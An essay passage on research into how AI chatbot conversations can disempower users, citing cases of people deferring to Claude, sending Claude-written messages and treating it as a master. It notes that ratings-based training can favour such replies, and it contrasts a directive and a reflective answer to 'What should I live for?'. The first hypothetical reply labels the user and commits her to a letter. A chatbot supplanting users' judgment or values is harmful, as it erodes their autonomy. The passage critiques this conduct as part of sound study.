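Claude didn't usually push people into this. They asked it what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner loved them, and mostly accepted the answer. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. A very small number treated Claude as a master, and one summary describes users who said serving it was the meaning of their existence. It's hard to think of a clearer case of the relationship objection, though some of these conversations may have been role-play.

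Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. When conversations showed signs that users had actually made a judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values, ratings were below average. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings, probably because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false.

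People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and someone may give a thumbs up because the advice was good. But the pattern is a problem for any company that trains its models on users' immediate reactions. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random.

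In the ratings data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude might have changed, different people might have started leaving ratings, or users might have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The researchers' result on distorted value judgments is the most relevant to purpose and the least certain. They found no confirmed cases in their main sample, but they could see only one conversation at a time and confirmed a case only if the person expressed regret in it. Someone who slowly adopts a chatbot's idea of a good life over two years may never notice the change or regret it.

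Sharma and colleagues also take a side in the philosophical dispute when they define disempowerment, because they treat values as something people must discover for themselves. They accept that deferring isn't always disempowering, but they would still count it as a harm if Claude replaced a selfish man's values with kinder ones. Enoch's argument suggests that such a man might sometimes do better to defer. Sartre would object to the word "discover", because he thought people create their values by what they do. If he was right, when a chatbot asks Helen what she truly values, those values may not exist until she acts.

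### Two answers to "What should I live for?"

Suppose Helen had typed "What should I live for?" in her first message about her future, after describing her old job. A chatbot might reply:

> You should live to help others. You're a natural carer, and flood preparation is your calling. I've written a letter to the council offering your services. Send it tonight.

Or it might reply:

> I can't settle that for you, but I can help you think about it. You wrote most about ringing families after a flood. That could point to flood preparation or advice work, or could just mean you miss being needed. Which sounds closest? Before you decide, you could spend two Saturdays with a local flood group and ask someone who knows you well what they think. If you'd like my opinion, I'll give it with my reasons.

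The first reply might be right, since Helen did choose flood preparation, but it gives her almost no reasons to examine and labels her after a few sentences. The letter also commits her to something before she has found out whether she likes it.

The second reply bases its suggestions on what she wrote, so she can check whether its interpretation is right. It offers more than one explanation, including an unflattering one. Two Saturdays with a flood group would give her first-hand experience, which no explanation can replace, and show her whether the work bores her. The reply also suggests that she talk to someone who knows her and will still be around next year.

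A system can give its opinion and still leave the choice with the user. If Helen asks what it thinks and it keeps replying with questions, it's being evasive and not very useful. It can say that flood preparation looks like the best fit, explain why, and tell her what it doesn't know, such as how she copes when she's in the room with people in distress. In later conversations, it could ask her to explain in her own words why the work matters before it offers a summary. It could also ask whether the visits still seem worthwhile instead of only counting them.

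The second reply would be wrong for someone in danger. A person who asks "What should I live for?" may be thinking of suicide, and a system that answers them with a list of volunteering options has misread the question. Sharma and colleagues write that in a crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. In that case, the system should ask directly about suicide and help the person reach someone who can keep them safe.

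Good replies also wouldn't solve the problem of having one system advise millions of people. It could give each user careful advice and still suggest mediation twice as often as music overall. To detect such a pattern, a company would have to compare the system's suggestions across many conversations and let outside researchers check the results.

Helen might well give the first reply a thumbs up and find the second tiresome, because it leaves her with more to do. A company that trained its chatbot only on those ratings could get more replies like the first. It could instead ask users a few months later whether they had kept up what they chose, and whether they could still say why.
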